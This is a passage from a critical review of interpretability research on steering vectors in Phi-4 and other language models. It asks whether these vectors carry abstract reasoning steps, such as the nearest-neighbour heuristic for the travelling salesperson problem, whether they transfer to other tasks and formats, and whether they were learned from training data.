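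Braun found two properties of the examples that predict how reliable a vector will be. The first is whether the individual examples change the model's activity in similar directions. The second is how well the vector's direction separates examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite, which he measured with

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 3 units apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 3 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 3 instead, d′ falls to 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

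The same measurements would be possible for Phi-4, using nearest-neighbour steps from different responses. They might show that the vector works on most steps, or that a large effect on some outweighs the opposite effect on others. Individual steps may well vary, because a behaviour does not always appear in the text at the point where the model becomes likely to produce it. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model regenerated its text from just before reasoning behaviours that researchers had located by keywords, the behaviour came back only about one time in six. Lippl and colleagues located steps by clustering activity rather than by keywords, but they too averaged over every token in the cluster.

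### Does choosing a city lead to adding up distances?

Lippl and colleagues also looked at how the vectors interfere with each other. At its best setting, the nearest-neighbour vector made Phi-4 start adding up distances 34.9% sooner. The distance vector, at its own best setting, reduced the share of nearest-neighbour tours by 100%. They suggest that this asymmetry follows the usual order of the steps, in which a model picks cities and then adds up the tour's length, so the earlier operation brings on the later one but not the reverse.

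The figures are weak evidence for the second half of this claim. Phi-4 stops proposing tours at that setting, so the absence of nearest-neighbour tours doesn't show how the two operations are related. When Lippl and colleagues searched all the settings for the largest effect on nearest-neighbour tours, the distance vector raised their share by 22.2%, and 10.1 percentage points remained after subtracting the effect of late injection. So the reverse effect seems to occur at settings where Phi-4 still writes tours.

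The first half has a simpler explanation than a link between two internal operations. Once Phi-4 has written a tour, the obvious next step is to add up its length. Anything that made Phi-4 write a promising tour sooner, including a sentence in the prompt, could have the same effect.

The path-generation vector is a more useful comparison because it leaves plenty of tours to examine. At its best setting, it raised the number of tours by 143.9% and lowered the share of nearest-neighbour tours by 41.4%. The nearest-neighbour vector raised that share and hardly changed the number of tours.

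### What similar vectors do in other models

Research on other models suggests that vectors like these mostly draw on abilities a model already has. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 12 short tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capital cities, in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, the vectors tended to work best on tasks the model could already do without examples or injection, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. If the vectors supplied the missing procedure themselves, they should have helped with tasks the models couldn't do.

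Nadaf also checked whether the vectors contain recognisable words. Vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time still pointed towards incoherent tokens such as "deo" and "aber", with hardly any correct answers among the top 50. He then used the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to its middle layers, to see whether the answer was already readable there. For capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, injecting the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the correct capital was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer, compared with 5.6% without injection. Nadaf concludes that function vectors are instructions for later layers to carry out.

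This conclusion holds better for some models than for others. In one version of Mistral, injecting the vector for naming an object's colour made the answer readable in 92% of cases, up from 1%. Nadaf also trained a small neural network to decode the models' activity, and it recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where a vector worked but the logit lens failed. This means the information was sometimes present in a form that the output matrix couldn't decode. His tasks need only a few words of output, whereas Phi-4 has to keep choosing cities over a long response.

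Vectors for longer reasoning can depend on later layers too. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. They computed a vector from Llama-3.1-8B's activity shortly before the text backtracks, then tested it on that model and on a version DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning. The vector made the reasoning model write backtracking words such as "wait" more often but had no such effect on the original, so the difference must lie in how the two models respond to it. The vector didn't point towards these words at the layer where it worked best. However, they measured backtracking by counting words, and random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common.

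### Selecting a procedure and executing it

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example of stronger evidence of execution. They trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit, a 0 or 1 that depends on the order of the moves. Shih and colleagues flipped this bit in the model's internal activity without changing the written text, then checked what the model wrote after the next move.

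In two versions of the task, the model continued from the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Shih and colleagues then kept the edit but changed the next move, and the model's prediction changed to match. This shows that the model was using the edited bit in its calculation, because an edit that merely favoured one answer would not have produced this pattern.

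Shih and colleagues then examined function vectors for two word tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors changed the answers, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference in the models' own activity between a prompt that demonstrates the task and one with shuffled answers. When the researchers shortened the vectors to that typical length, almost all of the effect disappeared. Copying in the model's own activity from a successful run, at the same single layer and token, also had almost no effect.

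In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the right one when both had the same length, but in Llama only the right vector worked. A vector can therefore control a model's behaviour without reproducing the activity that normally produces that behaviour, and it may not be specific to its task. These results come from one task and one layer per model, and the natural signal may still be spread over several layers or tokens.

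It is hard to tell whether the nearest-neighbour vector is unnaturally large in the same way. Lippl and colleagues found that strengths slightly above 1 generally worked best, while Shih and colleagues used 15 and 10. These numbers aren't comparable because the two groups built their vectors differently. A fair test would compare the length of the injected vector with the change in Phi-4's activity when it reaches a nearest-neighbour step without the injection. It would also include random vectors of the same length, whereas the main AlgoTrace comparison uses only other primitive vectors.

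The best-supported explanation for the part of the effect that words don't account for is that the vector makes Phi-4 more likely to select a strategy it could already use. Phi-4 must have written some nearest-neighbour tours without any injection, because their share couldn't have risen by a percentage from zero. With 13 cities, two clusters that GPT-4o labelled as the nearest-neighbour heuristic were more common in Phi-4's responses than in Phi-4-Reasoning's.

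The nearest-neighbour vector may carry a procedure, but the experiments provide no direct evidence that it does. Subtracting the distance vector made Phi-4 less likely to add up distances, which could mean either that the model lost the ability or that it could still add them up but did something else. A more informative test for nearest neighbour would be to check whether subtracting its vector makes Phi-4 pick the wrong city while it is still searching for the nearest one.

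If the vector selects a strategy, that strategy could still be memorised. Phi-4 is unlikely to be just filling a text template with plausible cities, because a random six-city tour from city 0 has only about a 1 in 120 chance of being a nearest-neighbour tour. It must therefore be using the distances somehow when it writes these tours, but a rule that works only for small maps or two-digit numbers would produce the same result.

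## Do the primitives carry over to other tasks, formats and combinations?

Reuse of a primitive in new settings is evidence that it is an abstraction, because a general procedure should work wherever its inputs occur. Someone who can pick the nearest city from a list of distances can also pick the cheapest flight from a list of prices, since both tasks require finding the smallest number. A pattern memorised from travelling salesperson solutions would be of little use for choosing flights.

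That evidence is harder to interpret when it comes from vectors. A vector that only selects a strategy may fail in a new setting because the model selects that strategy differently there, even if the strategy is general. A vector may also affect a new task for reasons unrelated to the primitive it is named after.

Lippl and colleagues set two conditions for transfer. When they inject a vector v from one task into another, it must increase the model's activation along v, and it must increase the behaviour associated with v. At the layer of injection, the first condition holds automatically:

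⟨v, h + αv⟩ = ⟨v, h⟩ + α‖v‖²

The left side measures how far the activity points along v after the injection. The last term is positive for any positive strength α, so this measure rises regardless of how the vector affects behaviour. Only the second condition therefore tests that effect, and it requires the specific behaviour associated with the vector, not just any change.

### Picking the first or last city

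The first transfer experiment began with two toy tasks. In one, a model reads a short path, such as T-P-Q-V, and answers with the first node (T). In the other, it answers with the last (V). Lippl and colleagues extracted a vector for each task from prompts with worked examples. They then cut off Phi-4's travelling salesperson traces just after a path and let the model continue for 20 tokens with one of the vectors added at layer 17. They recorded whether the first city the model mentioned was the path's first city, its last, or another one. They used only paths that start and end at different cities, which excludes complete tours.

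The first-node vector made Phi-4 mention the first city significantly more often, and the last-node vector did the same for the last city (p < 10⁻⁶ for both). Neither vector significantly increased mentions of the other city (p = 0.88 for the first-node vector, p = 0.74 for the last-node vector). These two high p-values are less informative than they look. Only one city can be mentioned first, so promoting one end of the path tends to reduce mentions of the other.

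The last-node result is more convincing than the first-node result. The last city differs from path to path, so a fixed vector can't contain its number and Phi-4 must get it from the text. The first city is often city 0, so a vector that made Phi-4 write "0" or return to the start to complete the tour would have much the same effect as one that made it look up the first node.

Even the last-node vector may only make Phi-4 repeat the city it has just written. That operation works on new inputs, but it is much simpler than finding the nearest city. Lippl and colleagues also built toy tasks that would be harder to imitate, such as naming the node that follows C in D-C-N-J, but they report the travelling salesperson experiment only for first and last nodes. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) makes the related, more general point that a function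 vector's effects don't by themselves show whether it is a fixed signal for a task or part of an operation that depends on the input.

### Vectors from competition mathematics

For the second experiment, Lippl and colleagues took four vectors from solutions to AIME problems and injected them into Phi-4 while it worked on the travelling salesperson problem, at layer 17 and strength 1. All four increased both the share of nearest-neighbour tours and the number of distinct tours:

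| Vector from AIME | Share of nearest-neighbour tours | Distinct tours |
|---|---|---|
| `verification` | +6.2% | +1.29 |
| `spatial_reasoning` | +6.1% | +0.97 |
| `solve_equation` | +3.7% | +1.13 |
| `plan_final_answer` | +2.8% | +1.18 |

All eight increases are statistically significant. The second column seems to give absolute changes, which would mean each vector made Phi-4 write about one more tour. Lippl and colleagues interpret the results as transfer of spatial reasoning and verification, and suggest that different kinds of reasoning may share universal building blocks.

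The result for `solve_equation` makes this interpretation doubtful. The nearest-neighbour heuristic involves no equations, yet this vector raised the share of nearest-neighbour tours more than `plan_final_answer` did, and it added more tours than `spatial_reasoning` did. By the paper's definition, transfer of equation-solving would mean that Phi-4 solved more equations. The `plan_final_answer` vector lengthened the search, although planning a final answer might be expected to shorten it.

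At the same layer and a similar strength, the nearest-neighbour vector raised that share by only 0.7%. The two experiments may not be exactly comparable, but it is odd that four vectors from mathematics problems promoted the behaviour more than the vector named after it.

A general push toward longer deliberation would explain all of this. Lippl and colleagues point out that Phi-4-Reasoning typically writes more tours, including more nearest-neighbour tours. Half of the responses they used to find the AIME clusters came from that model, and the cluster for verifying a result or trying another approach appears almost exclusively in its responses. Since they didn't subtract the average activity over the rest of the text, all four vectors may share a component that promotes lengthy reasoning. If this component makes Phi-4 keep searching instead of settling on an answer, the nearest-neighbour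 tour is an obvious candidate for it to try.

The larger effects of `verification` and `spatial_reasoning` on nearest-neighbour tours fit the idea of shared building blocks, because checking and spatial reasoning seem more relevant to routes than equations are. But the significance tests compare each vector with no injection, not with the other vectors, so the differences between vectors could be due to chance. It would help to subtract the average AIME activity from each vector. The effects should then survive and become more distinct if the vectors carry separate operations, but mostly disappear if the vectors mostly carry a habit of deliberating. A vector from an AIME cluster of punctuation would be another useful control.

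Lippl and colleagues also clustered travelling salesperson and AIME solutions together and found that the two tasks share many clusters. This is weaker evidence than injection, since solutions to any two problems share features such as sums, headings and phrases like "let me check".

These experiments all move vectors into the travelling salesperson problem, so none of them tests whether the nearest-neighbour vector works in other tasks. The most direct test of whether "go to the nearest city" is a reusable step would be to inject that vector while Phi-4 assigns shops to warehouses, or chooses among flights by price, and check whether the model picks the smallest number more often.

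### Adding two vectors together

The third experiment combined two operations. In one of Lippl and colleagues' toy tasks, the model names the last node of a path, and in another it names the node with the higher reward. The composite task gives the model two paths and some rewards, and asks which of the two last nodes has the higher reward. In their example, the paths are B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V. The prompt lists rewards of 65 for A and 75 for Y for the first path, and 15 for V and 45 for Y for the second. The answer is A. A model that only compared rewards would answer Y, which has the highest reward but isn't on either path, while one that only looked for last nodes would still have to choose between A and V.

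Llama-3-8B could do the composite task only when the prompt contained worked examples. Adding either vector improved its performance without examples, and adding the sum of both brought it almost to the level it reached with examples. The same method had mixed results in Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and several Qwen models. Lippl and colleagues suggest that models may differ in how they combine operations.

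The sum is also a stronger intervention than either vector alone, which could account for some of its advantage. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They extracted one function vector from worked examples of a task and another from written instructions for it. Adding both usually worked better than adding one, but for some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. Lippl and colleagues don't report this control, and always choosing a last node would be right about half the time. If doubling the last-node vector also brought Llama-3-8B close to its performance with examples, their result would be weak evidence that operations can be combined.

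Adding vectors also can't express the order of two steps, because v + w equals w + v. Starting from 5, adding 10 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling and then adding 10 gives 20, but the "add 10" and "double" vectors have the same sum either way. Something else in the model would have to determine the order. The prompt layout in the composite task makes it fairly clear what to do, and Llama-3-8B could already do the task with examples. The summed vector may therefore have triggered an existing ability instead of creating a new one from two parts.

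### The same concept in a different format

If a vector stands for an abstract operation, it should stay much the same however the question is asked. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They presented seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals and past tenses, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

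The function vectors for one concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, whereas vectors for different concepts in the same type of format were very similar. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average cosine similarity within a format type was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. So the multiple-choice vector for antonyms was much more similar to the multiple-choice vector for plurals than to the open-ended vector for antonyms. The vectors still clustered by format when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters.

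Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads that represent a concept independently of format. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and measured how closely the similarities matched a pattern of high values when two prompts share a concept and low values otherwise. They summed the outputs of the best-matching heads and called the result a concept vector. None of these heads was among the five most important function-vector heads in any of the four models, and the top 20 of each kind had at most four in common.

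To compare how the two kinds of vector steer a model, they wrote ambiguous prompts. In one, the first three examples are English antonyms, the next two are translations from English into French, and the final word is "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B follows the translations. It gives a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French word *salé*, and only 2% to "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors from each of the three formats, which had these effects in percentage points:

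| Format the vector came from | Largest gains from the function vector | Gain in "sweet" from the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | +35 |

The function vector from French prompts carried the idea of an antonym, but in French. It promoted "su" and "dou", the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean sweet. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model write the opening bracket of an answer such as "(d)", and "sweet" was not among the five tokens it promoted most. The concept vectors promoted "sweet" every time.

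Concept vectors usually have smaller effects than function vectors when the formats match. The "salty" example may also overstate their effect somewhat, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the strength and number of heads using antonym prompts. More seriously, concept vectors have very little effect on a prompt without examples, so they can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but can't introduce one. The models therefore contain a fairly abstract representation of "antonym", but the heads that mainly drive their answers carry a version tied to the format.

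AlgoTrace builds its primitive vectors from function-vector heads, which Lippl and colleagues chose using word tasks with open-ended examples. The nearest-neighbour vector could therefore represent "nearest neighbour, in a written solution that lists legs with arrows". Extracting it again from problems that present distances in a table, or that use named towns, would show how much it depends on the format. Which heads matter may also depend on whether a prompt gives examples or only instructions, as the travelling salesperson prompt does. Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt and found only seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B.

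Near-orthogonal vectors don't seem to rule out a shared procedure. Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another, and found that some of the same function-vector heads mattered across formats. Copying outputs from multiple-choice to open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23 for a single head, though copying in the other direction raised it by only 0.02. Different vectors could therefore start the same later computation.

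Second, Nadaf found that the cosine similarity between two vectors is a poor predictor of whether one will work in place of the other. He extracted vectors from eight wordings of each task and tested each on the other seven. Across tasks, the correlation between cosine similarity and successful transfer was between −0.20 and 0.13. For the plural task in two Gemma models, accuracy was above 99% whether or not the wording matched. The largest loss in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was about 18 percentage points, for translation into Spanish.

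Nadaf's wordings differ from each other much less than an open-ended question differs from a multiple-choice one, and each names the task or gives another keyword for it. He also subtracted the model's activity on prompts without examples, which may have removed some of the formatting that ordinary function vectors keep. His results weaken the argument from geometry alone, but they don't account for the bracket in the "salty" example. Even small changes of format sometimes matter. Cheng and Zhang (2026) report in *Single-Position Intervention Fails* that capitalising a word did not transfer at all to a version of the task that put a full stop after the word.

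### Do models reuse the steps they have learned?

Another way to study reuse is to teach a model the parts of a task and check whether this helps it learn the whole. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained models with the LLaMA architecture from scratch on four composite tasks. In one, the model follows a chain through a sequence of words, where the last two characters of each chain word match the first two of the next, and writes down each chain word's right-hand neighbour. The parts of this task include copying a sequence and following the chain without the neighbours.

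In Thomm and colleagues' experiments, the model learned every part, but needed about ten times as many examples to learn the whole task as to learn all the parts together. Adding the parts to its training brought no clear benefit over training on the whole task alone, so it seems to have learned the combination almost from scratch. There was some sign of reuse in the other direction, because a model that had first learned the whole task learned one of the parts more easily. Thomm and colleagues take this to mean that a model's solution may be partly compositional even when the model didn't learn it by combining parts it already knew.

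These models had at most about 150 million parameters and were trained only on artificial tasks, so their results show what this kind of training does, not what a large language model can do. Larger models were already improving at the time. GPT-4 solved none of the chain problems with written reasoning, but OpenAI's o1-preview solved 70% when the prompt described the procedure.

Later research found that large models still often fail to combine steps they can do separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used two-step questions, such as finding the author of a book and then the author's year of birth. They measured how often a model got the combination wrong when it could do both steps separately. On four tasks, the smallest Llama 3 model failed 72% of the time, and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, failed 39% of the time. GPT-4o failed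 49% of the time, compared with 18% for o4-mini, which can reason before answering. Phi-4's travelling salesperson traces are closer to o4-mini's case, because Phi-4 writes down each intermediate result and can use it in the next step.

A model that correctly answers a question combining two tasks may not have computed the intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for that result in the middle layers of a small Llama 3 model. When the model had to give the antonym of a word in Spanish, the English antonym usually appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the model got the year right. Nadaf's results show that the logit lens can miss information, but Khandelwal and Pavlick reached similar conclusions with a second decoding method and by intervening on the model's activity. The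 model seems to compute some combinations in steps and retrieve others directly. Llama-3-8B's success on the composite path task could come from either process.

Reinforcement learning has taught models to combine skills in some experiments but not in others. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two skills together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After training, their models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and expressions with unfamiliar structures, which suggests that they reused solutions to smaller parts. However, they remained unreliable on expressions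 with most of the nesting on the right, though they did better on other expressions that were nested just as deeply. A fully general way of combining steps should depend less on where the nesting falls.

Part of the disagreement may come from whether the models had already seen combined problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned one model on single problems in finite-field arithmetic and another on those problems plus some two-part combinations, then used reinforcement learning to train both on combinations of three to five parts. Only the second model improved, although the first could solve the individual problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) similarly found that training on two-part problems helped models with three-part ones. But *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its result is in tension with work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to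 combine skills it already has.

If prior examples of combining steps do matter, Phi-4-Reasoning's ability to choose cities, add up distances and compare tours may depend on having seen similar sequences in training. It could still apply each step to new numbers, but it might not be able to chain the same steps in an unfamiliar order.

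## Were the primitives learned from training data, and does that count against them?

Phi-4 very probably learned the nearest-neighbour heuristic from its training text, because textbooks, lecture notes and code libraries often describe it. Whether this counts against the primitive depends on which of these claims are true:

- *Solved problems.* Phi-4's training text contained travelling salesperson problems with their solutions.
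- *Descriptions.* The text contained explanations of the heuristic, in words or in code.
- *Mere reproduction.* Phi-4 can only repeat routes or steps that were in its training text.

A primitive that merely reproduced training data would be a memorised pattern, but the other two claims don't imply mere reproduction. One child can learn long division from a textbook while another learns only the answers to its ten worked examples.

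Phi-4 is unlikely to recall whole solutions, because there are too many possible problems. In the six-city instance that Lippl and colleagues print, all 15 distances lie between 26 and 46. With 21 possible values for each distance, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ such instances, or about 10¹⁷ if renumbering the cities doesn't count as making a new instance. Phi-4 trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Even if every token had been a separate solved problem, the training text would have covered only about one instance in 10,000. Microsoft also released Phi-4 before the benchmark study came out, which makes it less likely that the benchmark's own instances leaked into the training data.

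Some newer models have solved problems whose answers were in no training text. For example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in May 2026 in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The model can't have recalled the whole answer, but the result doesn't show how the model represents the building blocks of its argument.

Single steps are much easier to memorise than whole tours. There are only 4,005 pairs of different two-digit numbers, and a large corpus could easily contain a comparison of every pair. A model that had stored which number is smaller in each pair could find the nearest city on any map with two-digit distances, including maps it had never seen. Success on new maps therefore doesn't rule out memorisation of the steps.

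### What the Phi models trained on

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe the mixture of text that Microsoft used in the main stage of training:

| Type of text | Share of training | Unique tokens | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
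| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Academic papers, books and other acquired sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Microsoft's researchers made the synthetic text, which is text generated by a language model, by selecting passages from web pages, books and code and having language models turn them into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks. They also took existing code and generated instructions that it would fulfil. The original sources included GitHub, arXiv, forums and course material, all of which probably contain versions of the nearest-neighbour heuristic.

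One implementation on GitHub could therefore have reached Phi-4 as code, a programming exercise and a worked explanation, with some versions repeated about 14 times. Repetition makes it easier for a model to memorise particular examples, while different versions of the same method make it easier to learn what they have in common.

Microsoft made Phi-4-Reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts, with reasoning traces and answers from OpenAI's o3-mini (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*). The prompts mostly concern mathematics, science, coding and safety, with some logical puzzles. Abdin and colleagues call the travelling salesperson problem "nominally out-of-domain" because the training did not intentionally target it.

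This is weaker than saying the data contained no such problems. Microsoft filtered the data to remove questions from more than 20 benchmarks, but the travelling salesperson benchmark isn't on the list. Microsoft also rewrote some coding problems as word problems, which could have turned a programming exercise about shortest tours into something much like the benchmark's prompts. Lippl and colleagues claim slightly more than the technical report does when they write that the models "were not directly trained on our tasks".

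Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 30 to 60 percentage points on the travelling salesperson problem, 3-SAT and calendar planning. Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning skills generalise to domains the training did not target. A later version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, provides cleaner evidence, although the effect is smaller. Microsoft made it by applying reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning on about 6,400 mathematics problems, and it became about 5% more accurate on the travelling salesperson problem. This stage used only mathematics problems, without written solutions, so the model probably became better at using abilities it already had. It also writes responses 1.5 times as long on average, which gives it more room to search.

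The fine-tuning also provides some evidence that the model learned more than a text template. It began using the markers for a reasoning section very early in training, but its accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions kept improving after that. Abdin and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to reason, not just copying the format. They tracked accuracy only on mathematics and science, so the same may not hold for choosing cities.

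### Amortised reasoning

Lippl and colleagues concede that the models may use amortised reasoning, which reuses work done during training. A delivery driver who has planned thousands of routes may do something similar when she sees a good route at a glance.

Amortised reasoning can solve new problems, so it differs from looking up a stored answer. But its accuracy depends on how closely the new problem resembles the old ones. The driver's glance might fail in a city with an unusual street plan, where comparing every distance would still work.

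A model can amortise either the choice of a method or the result of applying it. Phi-4 might have learned in training that nearest neighbour is a good way to start, and still compare the distances on each new map. Or it might have learned to go straight from familiar patterns of distances to a likely next city, without comparing the distances. Only the second kind of amortisation would undermine the claim that Phi-4 has an abstract nearest-neighbour operation, and the concession by Lippl and colleagues covers both kinds.

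Neither of the Phi models' technical reports lists individual training documents, so outside researchers can't tell how much relevant text, such as solved tours, the models trained on. Nor can they check whether a sentence in one of Phi-4's traces copies a training document. Even if they had the full corpus, a search for "nearest neighbour" would miss translations, code that uses other names, and the same step in other problems, such as choosing the cheapest supplier. A search also can't show whether a document affected what the model writes.

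### Tracing a response back to its training text

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the two versions. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, but influence functions can estimate the result without retraining. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The influence of a document x on a response is

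influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f(θ) is the log-probability of the response, and L(x, θ) is the model's prediction error on the document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L describe how f and L change when the weights change slightly. H describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far extra training on one document would move the weights in each direction. The score is high if training more on the document would make the response more likely. A score of 1 means the log-probability rises by 1, making the response about 2.7 times as likely.

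H is too large to compute exactly for models of this size, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and trained it again. The model's accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

They then scored five million training documents for their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. With the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions.

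For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a reasoning step but were not among the 500 most influential. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation instead. Documents with the formula or code for a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. One of them was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line.

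Documents that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. We would expect this if a model learns a method from many documents and applies it to new numbers. It suggests that a model could learn nearest neighbour from code without storing any tours.

A text template could produce a similar correlation, since the same documents might teach a model how to lay out every slope calculation. Ruis and colleagues tested for this with control questions that look similar but need no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They still attribute some of the original correlation to the format of the steps. Their results also don't show how general the learned method is, because documents that explain slopes would be influential whether the method works for all numbers or only small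 ones.

The five million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, so the models could depend on rare documents outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but describe their results as "evidence, and not proof". They also calculated influence only through the multi-layer perceptrons and treated attention as fixed. The nearest-neighbour vector in AlgoTrace comes from attention heads, so the method would need to include attention to show how those heads learned their role.

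Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared models with their training data in a different way. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on an open corpus called the Pile, and counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer occur in the same document. From these counts they calculated

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

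They measured memorisation as the rank correlation between these probabilities and the model's own. A high correlation means that the model assigns a high probability to an answer when that answer often appears with the question in the corpus.

The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where it exceeded 0.35. It was not statistically significant for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends more on generalisation. But the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. A model that nearly always fails can have a low correlation without having learned any general method, so the GSM8K result is weak evidence about models that succeed.

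The study also shows that frequency alone isn't enough to tell memorisation from generalisation. In the larger models, performance on all four types of task tended to improve with the number of related phrase pairs in the corpus. Wang and colleagues point out that the models could be memorising, or the relevant data could be helping them generalise.

### Common tasks and probable answers

If a model depends on amortised reasoning, it should do better on tasks that are common in its training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that several language models did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones, even when the two should be equally difficult. The models also did better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text. For example, they reversed a list of words more accurately if the reversed list formed a likely sequence.

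The same researchers also tested whether training on reasoning removes these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 five pairs of common and rare tasks. Earlier models had much lower accuracy on the rare versions, but o1 did about equally well on both. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters with 99.9%.

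The difference returned when the tasks became harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. The researchers also gave it messages in a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the internet, while a shift of 12 is rare. o1 decoded both about equally well when the text was probable, but it decoded the common shift more accurately when the text was less probable.

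The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable. It also used more tokens to decode improbable messages, although decoding applies the same operation to each letter.

It seems likely that o1 can carry out the decoding procedure but that its tendency to write probable text sometimes leads it to the wrong answer. If it only retrieved memorised messages, it would almost never decode improbable ones correctly, because they are unlikely to be in the training text. It is harder to reconcile a fully general procedure with o1 doing better on a shift of 13 than on 12, since such a procedure should handle any shift equally well. The model may have a separate shortcut for 13, the more common shift.

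Phi-4 might have a similar bias toward tours that visit the cities in numerical order. The sequence 0-1-2-3-4-5-0 is much more common in text than 0-5-4-1-3-2-0. If Phi-4 picked the nearest city more reliably when the correct tour was in numerical order, the probability of the text would be affecting how it carries out the step.

Lippl and colleagues note that reasoning models are less sensitive to task probability, and suggest that primitives such as verification may help explain a shift from memorisation to combining steps. The evidence they cite for lower sensitivity comes from o1, not a Phi model. The preview version of o1 dates from September 2024, so current models may show smaller effects.

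### Memorisation can build on a general procedure

A network can also memorise examples using the same components it uses to reason. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. For instance, the training data might give the sum of 3012 and 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct answer, so the model could only learn the wrong answers by memorising them.

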